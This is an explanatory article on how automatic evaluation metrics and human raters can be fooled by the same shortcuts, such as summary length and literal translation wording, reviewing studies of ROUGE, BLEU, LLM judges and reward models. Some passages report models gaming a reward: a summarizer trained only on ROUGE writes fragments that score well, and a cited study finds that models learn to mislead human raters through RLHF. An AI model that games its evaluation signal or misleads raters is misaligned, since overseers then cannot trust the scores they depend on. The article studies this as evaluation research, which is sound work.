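# When automatic metrics and human raters are fooled by the same shortcut

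## Two ways of judging an output, and how both can be wrong

Developers of systems that write summaries, translations, answers to questions and computer programs need to know whether a new version is better than the last. They usually either calculate an automatic score, which takes seconds, or ask people to rate the outputs. Human ratings are treated as the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple large-scale manual evaluation of summaries would take over 3,000 hours of human work. So developers rely on the automatic score from day to day and occasionally check that it agrees with human ratings.

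An automatic metric and human raters can agree that an output is good and both be wrong if they respond to the same shortcut, meaning a feature that raises an output's score without making it better at its task. Padding and a confident tone may be such shortcuts. A shared miss is a bad output that both the metric and the raters accept.

### Automatic scores

The older scores are reference-based metrics, which measure how closely an output matches a human-written text for the same input, called the reference. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the words or runs of n consecutive words (n-grams) that the two texts share. Lin gives the example of a reference sentence that reads "police killed the gunman".

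- **Recall** is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. "Police kill the gunman" has three of the four, so its recall is 0.75.
- **Precision** is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference. "Police killed the gunman on Friday night" has perfect recall but a precision of 4/7, because three of its seven words match nothing.
- **F1** combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where P is precision and R is recall. The Friday-night sentence gets 0.73.

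Lin defined the basic version of ROUGE as recall alone, so the three extra words don't lower the score. Matching words is also a crude way to measure whether meanings match. On two-word runs, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score, since each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. The ROUGE-L variant looks for the longest series of words in the same order, gaps allowed, and gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5.

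BLEU, the classic metric for translation, starts from precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, illustrate it with the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision would be perfect. BLEU caps the credit for a word at the number of times it occurs in a reference, here two, so the output gets 2/7. The full score is the geometric mean of these capped precisions for runs of one to four words, multiplied by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 when the output is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r that of the reference. It is needed because an output of just "of the" has perfect precision on both single words and pairs if a reference contains that phrase. The cap and the penalty block shortcuts that the inventors anticipated.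 They knowingly left in place another problem, that "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", and expected such errors to average out over a large test set.

A learned metric is a model trained to predict human ratings, so it can give credit for a correct paraphrase. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, MetricX-25, which a Google team built by training a 12-billion-parameter language model on ratings from the yearly WMT translation competitions. The ratings also limit the metric, and the team had to add artificial examples of faults that are scarce in the rated data, such as fluent translations unrelated to the source. Developers also train reward models on human ratings, then use their predictions as the reward when training another model.

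An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate outputs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three forms: the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. Padding could fool early judges. When the researchers padded 23 answers containing lists with a reworded copy of each answer's own list, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. This weakness has largely gone, at least in head-to-head comparisons. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between an answer's extra length and the verdict.

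For code, the automatic signal is usually a set of unit tests. Each test runs the program on a prepared input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a sorting program given 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. Passing the tests doesn't show that the program works on other inputs.

### Human ratings

What a rater can catch depends heavily on what the rater sees.

Crowd workers, who take small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, typically score an output on a scale or rank several outputs. Some studies show them the source text and a reference, and others show only the output. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) point out in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that fluency ratings don't consider the source. In translation, the raters who give "direct assessments", which are single scores from 0 to 100, have mostly been non-experts.

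Professional translators get harder rating tasks. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they compare the translation with its source and mark every faulty stretch of text. They give each error a severity and a category. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) lists accuracy, fluency, terminology and style among the categories. A standard formula then adds 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets 7. Lower scores are better. A newer protocol, Error Span Annotation, keeps the marked stretches and severities, drops the categories and lets the rater choose an overall score. Professional marking isn't fully consistent either. In tests reported in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), agreement between annotators on MQM scores fell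 well below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

Users are the third group. On Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Zheng and colleagues introduced, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. It supplies no source document or correct answer, so a voter who does not already know the answer must either look it up or judge from the two texts alone.

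### Checking the metric against the raters

Researchers decide whether to trust a metric by testing how well its scores agree with human ratings, a process called meta-evaluation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form. Each output $X$ has a metric score $F(X)$ and a human score $Y$. A function, often a correlation, takes all the pairs $(Y, F(X))$ and returns one number, which is higher for a better metric.

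Meta-evaluation ranks metrics by how often they agree with human raters, without checking whether the outputs were actually good. Suppose six of ten answers are right, and the raters accept those six plus two wrong ones that read well. A metric that accepts only the six right answers agrees with the raters on eight of the ten. A metric that also accepts the two well-written wrong answers agrees on all ten, so meta-evaluation ranks it higher even though it makes the same two mistakes as the raters.

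The studies that introduced ROUGE and BLEU do not rule this out. The judges behind Lin's validation data for ROUGE compared each summary with one human-written summary and estimated how much of its content the output covered. They were therefore measuring overlap with a reference, much as ROUGE does, so a high correlation between their scores and ROUGE's would not show that a summary was true to the article. Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on translations from Chinese, using two groups of ten raters. The first group spoke only English and judged only readability and fluency, while the second were native Chinese speakers who could check the meaning. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the first group and 0.96 with the second. This gap is small and may mean nothing, since the study covered only five translation systems (two of them human), but BLEU's correlation was no lower with the raters who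 could not check the meaning.

LLM judges have the same problem. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the first and twentieth on the second. Differences in rank on MT-Bench are partly noise because the judges' scores are so close there. But Llama's raw agreement also fell from 84.1% to 66.4%, so a developer who had validated it on preferences would have badly overestimated its ability to spot a wrong answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that if people had no settled opinion on a question and answered anyway, a judge's high agreement with those answers is meaningless. Good results in one meta-evaluation also may not carry over to another dataset. The survey *The illusion of a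 perfect metric* (2025) found that follow-up studies often report inconsistent results or no correlation with human judgment.

### Why reviewing disagreements is not enough

The automatic metric and the human rater can each accept or reject an output. For continuous scores, "accept" means scoring the output above some cut-off or above the alternative. A bad output can therefore be accepted by both, rejected by both, accepted only by the metric, or accepted only by the rater.

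| A bad output | Raters accept it | Raters reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic signal accepts it** | Shared miss | Failure of the automatic signal, which raters catch |
| **Automatic signal rejects it** | Failure of the raters, which the automatic signal catches | Both catch it |

An expert who re-examines only the outputs on which the metric and the human raters disagree can find errors made by one of them, but not errors they share, because the expert never sees the outputs on which they agree.

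Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs. The automatic metric and the human raters agree on accepting 700 and rejecting 200, and they disagree on the other 100. An expert reviews those 100 and judges every one correctly. No one reviews the 700, which by definition include every bad output that both the metric and the raters accepted. The team would see the same counts whether all 700 were good or 150 of them were bad.

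Making the metric agree more with the raters improves its meta-evaluation score but can hide errors. Suppose 30 of the 100 disagreements are bad outputs that the metric rejected and the raters accepted. The team retrains the metric to match the raters on those 30. Agreement rises from 90% to 93%, but the expert no longer finds those 30 errors because nobody reviews outputs on which the metric and the raters agree.

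### A failure that people caught

In many well-known cases of a gamed metric, only one signal fails. In the standard example, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models in three ways to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One model learned to predict the reference summary word by word. A second started from the first and was trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as its only reward, which made higher-scoring summaries more likely. The third used a weighted mix of both objectives.

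For the human evaluation, the researchers picked 100 articles at random. Crowd workers saw the article, the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and for relevance (how well it captures the important parts).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
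| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, trails off into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, against 41.58 for the word-prediction model on the same article. ROUGE has no term for grammar, so fragments can score well whenever their words match. The raters saw the problem at once, and *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because it was known to be hard to read. This case belongs in the top right cell of the four-way table. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite it for this contrast between the metric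 and the raters, and argue that such failures do less harm because people who recognize a bad output can reject it.

The mixed model can make factual errors despite its good ratings. Its summary of the same race includes the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is false because Jenson Button drove for another team and the article's 11 races were not all in Bahrain. The raters scored readability and relevance but had no separate scale for accuracy. Paulus and colleagues do not give the ratings for that summary, so we can't conclude that both the raters and the automatic metric missed this error, but the example shows how both could miss one.

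### What it takes to establish a shared miss

A convincing case needs evidence that the output passed the automatic metric or that the metric's score rose with the shortcut, that actual human raters also accepted the output under known conditions, and that the output was bad. The evidence that it was bad must come from a check that does not depend on the suspected shortcut.

The third is the hardest to get. Wen and colleagues chose tasks that come with an answer key or a test suite. Their raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, while the answer key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The raters had ten minutes to judge a program, which was checked with a full test suite averaging 34 tests per problem. With a key or test suite, one can calculate a judge's false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts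 as right. A rater who approves 8 of 20 wrong answers has a rate of 40%. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) ranks a standard that experts prepare themselves above expert scores of the same outputs the judge scored, because only the prepared standard gives an independent reference point. The effect of using an output can also serve as the standard. Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe a project that generated letters urging smokers to quit and then counted how many recipients had stopped.

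A case with only two of the three is a candidate. *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis* (Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues, 2023) examined why BLEU was so good at telling systems apart on Newsroom, a set of rated news summaries. Raters gave systems that copy sentences from the article an average of 3.85, and systems that write their own sentences 2.5. BLEU tended to split them the same way, with scores near zero for the second group. Perhaps both BLEU and the raters rewarded copying. But copied sentences are less likely to contain invented facts, so the raters may have been right. The study has no independent check that could settle the question.

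## Summaries that score higher because they are longer

Whether padding a summary raises its score depends on the scoring formula. For example, a reference might have 10 words. Summary A also has 10 words, 6 of which match the reference. Summary B has 25 words, 9 of which match.

| | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Summary B | 25 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

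B has higher recall, which extra words never lower, while A has higher F1. But padding can raise F1 too. If m is the number of matching words, c the length of the summary and r the length of the reference, then $F1 = 2m/(c+r)$. Adding words raises F1 whenever the share of new words that match is above $m/(c+r)$, which is half the current F1. Summary A has an F1 of 0.60, so it gains from any addition in which more than 30% of the words match. Five extra words with only two matches would raise its F1 to 0.64. B has a lower F1 than A because only three of its 15 extra words, or 20%, match.

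Most of the experiments on length date from 2019 to 2023. The summarizers they tested are now obsolete, but several of the experiments varied length and little else, so they are still useful here.

### F1 also rises with length

Until about 2015, researchers usually compared summarizers at a fixed length. Neural systems then began to write summaries of varying lengths, and researchers moved from ROUGE recall to F1 on the grounds that F1 can penalize long summaries. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) checked whether it does in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* They ran four summarizers, including one that picked sentences at random, at a range of lengths on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For all four, F1 rose steeply with length at first and began to decline only at around 100 words.

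The 16 systems they then re-tested wrote summaries averaging 43 to 85 words, so all of them were on the rising part of the curve. Over that range, the random picker's ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.296, so a system could gain about five points without getting any better at choosing what to include. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) reported a similar effect in headline writing, where copying about the first 18 words of a sentence instead of the first 8 raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points.

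### Ratings depend on what the raters see

The most detailed human evidence comes from Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They collected ratings of 12 summarizers on 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles under four protocols. Three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test judged each summary.

- **Summary alone.** The rater imagines that the text summarizes a longer news article and scores how good it seems, from 1 to 5.
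- **With the article.** The rater scores how well the summary captures the article's key points. The instructions ask whether it contains "all and only the important aspects".
- **Against the reference.** The rater scores how similar the summary's information is to that of the reference, without seeing the article.
- **Fact by fact.** The researchers split each reference into very short facts, such as "David Ospina is a goalkeeper", and the raters mark which of them the summary contains. A penalty then lowers the score of any summary longer than the reference.

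The researchers averaged each system's scores and correlated the 12 averages with the systems' average summary lengths.

| Protocol | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.833 |
| With the article | 0.875 |
| Against the reference | −0.550 |
| Fact by fact, with the length penalty | −0.296 |

Raters who had the article gave higher scores to the systems that wrote more, even though the instructions told them to look for unimportant material. Their scores correlated at 0.926 with the scores raters gave without the article, so having the source apparently changed very little. Withholding the source can serve as a general test for shortcuts. Scores given with the article correlated at −0.247 with scores given against the reference, although both are supposed to measure whether a summary has the important content.

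The correlations above are based on only 12 averages, and the systems' average lengths ranged from about 55 to 78 words. For individual summaries, the correlations are weaker but still substantial, at 0.545 between length and the ratings made with the article, and 0.526 between the ratings made with and without it. The raters also disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22 for ratings made with the article, compared with about 0.75 for fact matching. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

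Some of that disagreement looks like personal taste. Liu and colleagues looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. When workers rated a summary's coverage with the article available, their ratings correlated more strongly with their own ratings made without the article (0.404) than with other workers' ratings made with it (0.188).

Length explained only part of the raters' preference. The researchers also tested GPT-3 and an older model, BART, whose summaries both averaged 69.5 words. When raters could see the article, they gave GPT-3's summaries 3.76 and BART's 3.52, although GPT-3's contained 27% of the reference's facts and BART's contained 37%. Smoother writing may have made GPT-3's summaries more attractive.

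### Only some metrics agreed with those raters

The 2022 data do not support the claim that every automatic metric gives higher scores to longer summaries, so metrics and raters may not always err together on padding. The table below shows how closely several metrics' rankings of the 12 systems matched the raters' ranking, measured by Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of each pair of systems. A value of 0.667 means that the metric and the raters put about five pairs in six in the same order, and 0 means that they agreed on half.

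| Metric | Raters with the article | Raters comparing with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.667 | −0.168 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.667 | −0.107 |
| QAEval | 0.515 | −0.076 |
| chrF | 0.424 | 0.199 |
| BERTScore | −0.182 | 0.779 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | −0.212 | 0.840 |

Scores from three metrics correlated fairly well with the ratings from people who had read the article: Lite³Pyramid, which automates the matching of facts; QAEval, which tests whether a summary supports the right answers to questions; and chrF, which compares runs of characters. The correlations for ROUGE F1 and for BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, were slightly negative, but with 12 systems they are hard to tell from zero.

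ROUGE-1 recall and ROUGE-1 F1 count the same matching words, but only F1 penalizes extra words, and they are at opposite ends of the table. Lite³Pyramid and QAEval probably behave like recall for a similar reason, since a longer summary has more chances to contain a given fact or answer. Word count alone did better than any of these metrics, at 0.727.

When a team chooses a metric by meta-evaluation, the result depends on which human ratings it uses. With reference-based ratings, the team would have chosen ROUGE F1. If its raters had read the article instead, it would have chosen Lite³Pyramid or ROUGE recall, and both its metric and its human ratings would have gone up with length.

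### Perhaps longer summaries deserve their scores

Longer summaries may score higher for a legitimate reason rather than because of bias. They have room for more of the article, and raters asked about key points may be noticing that they cover more of them.

The fact-by-fact results partly support this. Of the 12 systems, GSum wrote the longest summaries (77.6 words on average) and GLOBAL the shortest (55.5). GSum's summaries contained 44.5% of the facts in the references and GLOBAL's contained 36.4%, so GSum used 40% more words to convey 22% more of those facts. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were almost equal, at 45.5 for GSum and 45.2 for GLOBAL.

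Liu and colleagues put a price on the extra words with this formula:

$$\tilde f = e^{\min\left(0,\;\frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} \times f$$

f is the share of the reference's facts that the summary contains, and |s| and |r| are the word counts of the summary and the reference. A larger α makes the penalty milder, and the researchers set it to 2 for CNN/Daily Mail. A summary no longer than the reference has an exponent of 0, so it keeps its full score.

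Suppose the reference has 50 words and ten facts. A 50-word summary with five of the facts scores 0.50. For a 75-word summary with six of them, the penalty's exponent is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, which multiplies the score by 0.78 and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.47. With seven facts, the longer summary would score 0.55 and beat the shorter one. A longer summary therefore scores lower only when its extra words add too few facts. With the penalty, GSum scores 34.9 and GLOBAL scores 34.1.

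GSum's extra facts may still have been useful despite that near-tie, and a reader with time for 78 words might reasonably prefer its summaries. The researchers chose α so that the penalized score would no longer correlate with length across individual summaries, which means the formula removes any overall advantage of longer summaries, deserved or not.

Using the reference as the standard also poses a problem. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained raters compared CNN/Daily Mail references with the first three sentences of each article. On a 7-point scale, the opening sentences averaged 6.23 and the references 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, and the researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length accounts for most of the gap.

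The researchers then read the 20 comparisons (out of 143) in which raters had favored the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article, so the raters had good reasons to mark these references down. The dataset's references are highlights from news sites, often written for someone who has already seen the headline. A low score against such a reference is therefore weak evidence that a summary is bad. The long summaries in the 2022 comparison may have fooled both the metrics and the raters, but this has not been established.

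Sun and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty. In a small test, they asked workers to rate how well the opening sentences of news articles, taken at four maximum lengths, covered the key points. The workers saw a reference summary and could assume it contained every key point.

| Maximum length (words) | Informativeness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.13 |
| 70 | 4.55 |
| 90 | 4.94 |
| 110 | 5.22 |

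Each longer summary contained everything in the shorter ones, so it was at least as informative, and the raters answered the question about coverage correctly. Their answers to a second question, about how efficiently the summary conveyed the main point, showed no clear trend. Treating the coverage ratings as a measure of overall quality would be a mistake.

### Separating length from content

In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested whether metrics reward length itself by shuffling machine-written summaries among articles and scoring each against the reference for an unrelated article. A longer summary of the wrong article is no better than a short one, but most of the 14 metrics they tested still gave longer summaries higher scores. On CNN/Daily Mail, moving a summary up ten percentiles in length added 0.72 points to its ROUGE-1 score before shuffling and 0.46 after, so nearly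 two thirds of the gain had nothing to do with the article. After shuffling, the same increase in length lowered BERTScore by 0.42 points. Guo and Vosoughi collected no new human ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether human raters also favor longer summaries for their length.

In an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, raters made small edits to improve existing summaries of Reddit posts. Other raters, who didn't know which version was edited, then chose between the original and the edited version, and so did a reward model. Since every edit was meant as an improvement, a judge who looked only at quality should have preferred the edited version about as often when it was shorter as when it was longer.

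| Effect of the edit | Raters prefer the edit | Reward model prefers the edit | Raters and reward model agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Makes the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 80.2% |

The human raters and the reward model both missed more improvements when the edit shortened the summary, and the model missed more of these than the raters did. The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how often both made the same mistake. For shortening edits, the raters and the model disagreed 34.5% of the time, and their rates of preferring the edit add up to 142.2%. That sum counts an edit twice if both preferred it and once if only one did, so both preferred the edit in (142.2 − 34.5)/2, or about 54%, of cases. They agreed in 65.5% of cases, so both chose the original in the remaining 12% or so. If their mistakes had been independent, both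 would have chosen the original in 8% of cases. The same calculation for lengthening edits gives about 1%, which is what independence would predict.

This is the closest the older work on length comes to measuring an error shared by metrics and human raters. The measurement is imperfect because the agreement figures leave out comparisons in which the rater was unsure, and the only evidence that an edit improved a summary is the editor's own opinion. It may also be harder to improve a summary by cutting words than by adding a missing fact, in which case some of the shortening edits were probably not improvements.

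### Comparing summaries at equal length

Researchers have tried several ways to keep length out of a comparison. The simplest, proposed in the headline-writing paper, is to report average lengths and compare only systems in the same length bracket. This method can't be used to compare a terse system with a wordy one.

Sun and colleagues instead divided each system's ROUGE F1 by the F1 of randomly selected sentences at the same average length. Taking the first three sentences of the article, a standard baseline, gives 85 words and an F1 of 0.401. Random sentences of that length score 0.296, so the ratio is 1.35. A system that compressed its selected sentences to 43 words had a lower F1, 0.362, but a higher ratio, 1.47, because random selection at 43 words scores only 0.245. The correction did not automatically favor short summaries, though. A system that wrote 82 words also beat the three-sentence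 baseline, with a ratio of 1.38, so length does not fully explain its advantage.

For human preferences, Stiennon and colleagues used a statistical control. Their models had learned to write longer summaries than the references, because raters preferred them. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices, which in effect estimates

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = q_A - q_B + b\,\log\frac{\text{length of A}}{\text{length of B}}$$

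where the q terms stand for the quality of the systems that wrote the two summaries and b for the pull of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the difference in quality. The preference for the models over the references dropped by about 5%, and raters still preferred the summaries of the larger model about 65% of the time. Length had inflated the result without producing it. The adjustment can't tell a taste for padding from a reasonable preference for more content, however, since b absorbs both.

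A year later, some of the same researchers tried to address the problem through their instructions to raters. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarize whole novels piece by piece. They worried that if raters liked longer summaries, the model would learn to make its summaries as long as it was allowed to. So they told raters to judge each summary relative to its length. If one summary had 100 tokens (word fragments) and another had 200, raters had to imagine that these were the summaries' length limits and say which summary had used its limit better.

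Wu and colleagues reported that length then had an insignificant effect on ratings, and they dropped the statistical control. This is encouraging, especially as many of the raters had worked on the earlier project. But the researchers did not run the same comparisons without the instruction, and the texts and length limits had also changed. The budget may have removed the effect of length, or the effect may have been smaller for novels.

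### LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly tested whether LLM judges also favor longer outputs. Norman and colleagues found that extra length barely affects current judges' verdicts, but they studied answers to questions, not summaries. Their finding may not hold for every kind of output. In *AudioJudge* (2025), models that judged spoken answers tended to prefer the longer one even where human raters had called a tie.

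In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) held summary length roughly constant and looked for a different bias. They kept only articles whose human-written summaries had 95 to 105 words and told the summarizing models to write about 100 words. Nine small models (1 to roughly 12 billion parameters) then served as judges, choosing between the human summary and a machine-written one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same. They measured how closely the machine summary resembled the human one by averaging two ROUGE and two BLEU scores.

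The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the machine summary was strongest when it shared the fewest words with the human one. When the two were similar, the judges more often picked whichever came first or last. So equalizing length does not make a judge neutral. But ROUGE and BLEU give low scores to the summaries these judges preferred most strongly, so a team that used these metrics alongside a judge would see a disagreement it could investigate.

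Fang and colleagues did not test human raters, and they had no independent check of which summary was better. Some of their articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, and Stiennon and colleagues had found serious faults in that dataset's reference summaries, so the judges may sometimes have been right. The comparison is also imperfect because many of the most similar machine summaries were rewordings of the human one, produced with a separate prompt.

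*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used both human raters and stronger model judges, and its results suggest that they do not share a preference for length. The study compared human-written summaries of novels, legal documents, news and scientific material with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers saw the source and all six summaries without knowing who wrote them, scored each summary on four qualities and ranked them. The five models also served as judges, but no model's verdict counted toward the score of its own summaries.

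The human summaries were shorter relative to the source, and both crowd workers and LLM judges ranked them higher. Crowd workers preferred them to individual models' summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and LLM judges did so in 70% to 95%. Both groups also rated them higher for informativeness and faithfulness. Four automated fact-checking methods that looked up claims in outside sources also scored the human summaries higher on average, which supports the verdict with evidence that doesn't depend on impressions of the text.

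Several things may explain why these raters, unlike those in 2022, did not favor the longer texts. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues admitted only 167 of 787 applicants, all of whom had scored test summaries much as experts did. They asked about informativeness and conciseness separately, whereas the earlier raters gave a single score. They also used different datasets, whose references may be better than CNN/Daily Mail's. And nobody rated the same summary at two lengths, so the raters may still have had a preference for length that good content outweighed.

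The conciseness scores suggest that raters may not judge length very accurately. In a subset of 120 documents, the crowd workers rated the human summaries slightly less concise than the models' on four of the five datasets, even though the human summaries generally compressed their sources more. The researchers suspect that the models' simpler sentences made their summaries seem more concise than they were.

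## Translations that resemble the source wording or the reference

The source largely determines how long a translation should be, so padding matters less here than in summaries. Wording is much freer, and two good translations of the same sentence may share few words. Researchers suspect that both metrics and raters favor literal translations, which follow the source's phrasing and word order, and translations that happen to match the reference's wording. A translation can easily do both, because references tend to be literal too.

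### Why BLEU favors literal translations

Human translations usually carry traces of the source language, such as its word order. Linguists call such text "translationese". Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) explained in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* how this distorts BLEU. When the reference keeps the source's word order, an output that also keeps it will share more long runs of words with the reference than a freer translation will, however accurate the freer translation is.

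One example is the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The standard German translation keeps this order and ends with words meaning "as churches in Harlem have problems". A linguist's paraphrase reverses the order and means "The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent". Only 5 of the 11 pairs of adjacent words in the German paraphrase occur in the standard translation. If a machine copied the standard translation but ended it with "kämpfen", the dictionary word for "struggle", the churches would seem to be fighting someone. Yet 9 of its 10 word pairs would match, so on this part of BLEU the mistranslation would score 0.90 and the correct paraphrase 0.45.

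Freitag, Grangier and Caswell therefore had linguists paraphrase the reference translations. In a pilot with 100 sentences, the linguists changed too little to affect the scores, so the researchers asked for as much change as possible without altering the meaning. They then used BLEU to rank the 22 English-to-German systems from the 2019 WMT competition. Kendall's correlation between BLEU's ranking and the official human ranking was 0.72 with the original reference and 0.79 with its paraphrase. This means the share of system pairs that BLEU and the raters put in the same order rose from 86% to roughly 90%. Using two standard references raised the correlation only to 0.75, and adding two paraphrases to those did not raise it further. The standard references already supplied most of the matches, so literal translations kept their advantage.

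BLEU's agreement with the official raters rose slightly when the reference was less literal. It should have fallen if the raters had been as biased toward literal wording as BLEU is, which suggests that they had less of this bias, or none.

However, when Freitag and colleagues asked raters to compare the references with the source and score them from 0 to 100, the paraphrases scored lower than the originals. The original reference averaged 85.3 and its paraphrase 81.8, while a second reference averaged 86.7 and its paraphrase 80.8. The researchers suspected that part of the gap came from the rating task, since a translation in the same order as the source is easier to check. But linguists who change as much as possible may also lose some of the meaning, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

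### A paraphrase that came tenth and third

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a larger study by some of the same researchers, had professional translators look for the errors. It used ten English-to-German translations of the news articles in the 2020 WMT competition, seven from machine systems and three from people. One of the human translations was a paraphrase made with the "as much as possible" instructions. The researchers supplemented the existing official ratings with ratings from crowd workers and from two separate groups of six professional translators. The crowd workers and one group of professionals scored each sentence from 0 to 6 with the source in view. The other group marked errors under MQM, where lower scores are better.

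| Translation | Official rank | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1st | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| Human A | 4th | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| Human paraphrase | 10th | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| Best machine system by MQM | 3rd | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |
| Worst machine system by MQM | 8th | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) | 2.99 (10th) |

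The paraphrase came last in the official ratings, but both groups of professionals rated it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues took this as evidence that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate, and that professionals can recognize when a freer one is correct.

This reading has several problems. The official raters for this language pair were a mix of researchers and translators, not crowd workers, and the actual crowd workers ranked the paraphrase fifth. The official last place is also uncertain. After quality control, the campaign had fewer than one rating for every two sentences, and raters had scored different documents for different systems. The four lowest scores were almost equal (0.299 to 0.326 on a standardized scale), so the paraphrase could easily have come seventh.

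Comparing the crowd workers with the professionals on the 0–6 scale is more informative because both groups had the same task, although the professionals gave three ratings per sentence and the crowd workers gave one. The crowd workers scored the paraphrase 0.07 below the best machine system, while the professionals scored it 0.37 above that system. Expertise therefore seems to matter even when raters don't have to mark errors.

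But the ranks changed mainly because the professionals were harsher on the machine translations. They scored the best machine system 1.16 points lower than the crowd workers did, the paraphrase 0.72 lower and the two ordinary human translations 0.15 and 0.30 lower. If the crowd workers had just disliked free wording, the professionals should have raised the paraphrase's score. The crowd workers seem instead to have overlooked errors in fluent machine output. Literal wording may have helped hide those errors, but nobody measured how literal each translation was.

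The paraphrase also had a higher MQM penalty for accuracy errors (0.91) than the two ordinary human translations (0.47 and 0.58). Raters were therefore right to score it below those two. Their only mistake was to score it below machine translations that had more errors. The lower adequacy scores of the 2020 paraphrases may have been partly deserved too.

### Where metrics and raters made the same mistake

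The 2021 study also compared the metrics submitted to the 2020 competition with both sets of human ratings. When only machine systems were included, almost every metric agreed with MQM better than the official ratings did. For these systems, the metrics' errors evidently differed from the raters', and the official ratings were less reliable than the metrics.

The result changes when human translations join the comparison. The table shows the metrics' average Kendall correlation with each set of ratings.

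| Translations compared | With official ratings | With MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, machine only | 0.436 | 0.637 |
| English to German, machine and human | 0.387 | 0.123 |
| Chinese to English, machine only | 0.309 | 0.443 |
| Chinese to English, machine and human | 0.426 | 0.159 |

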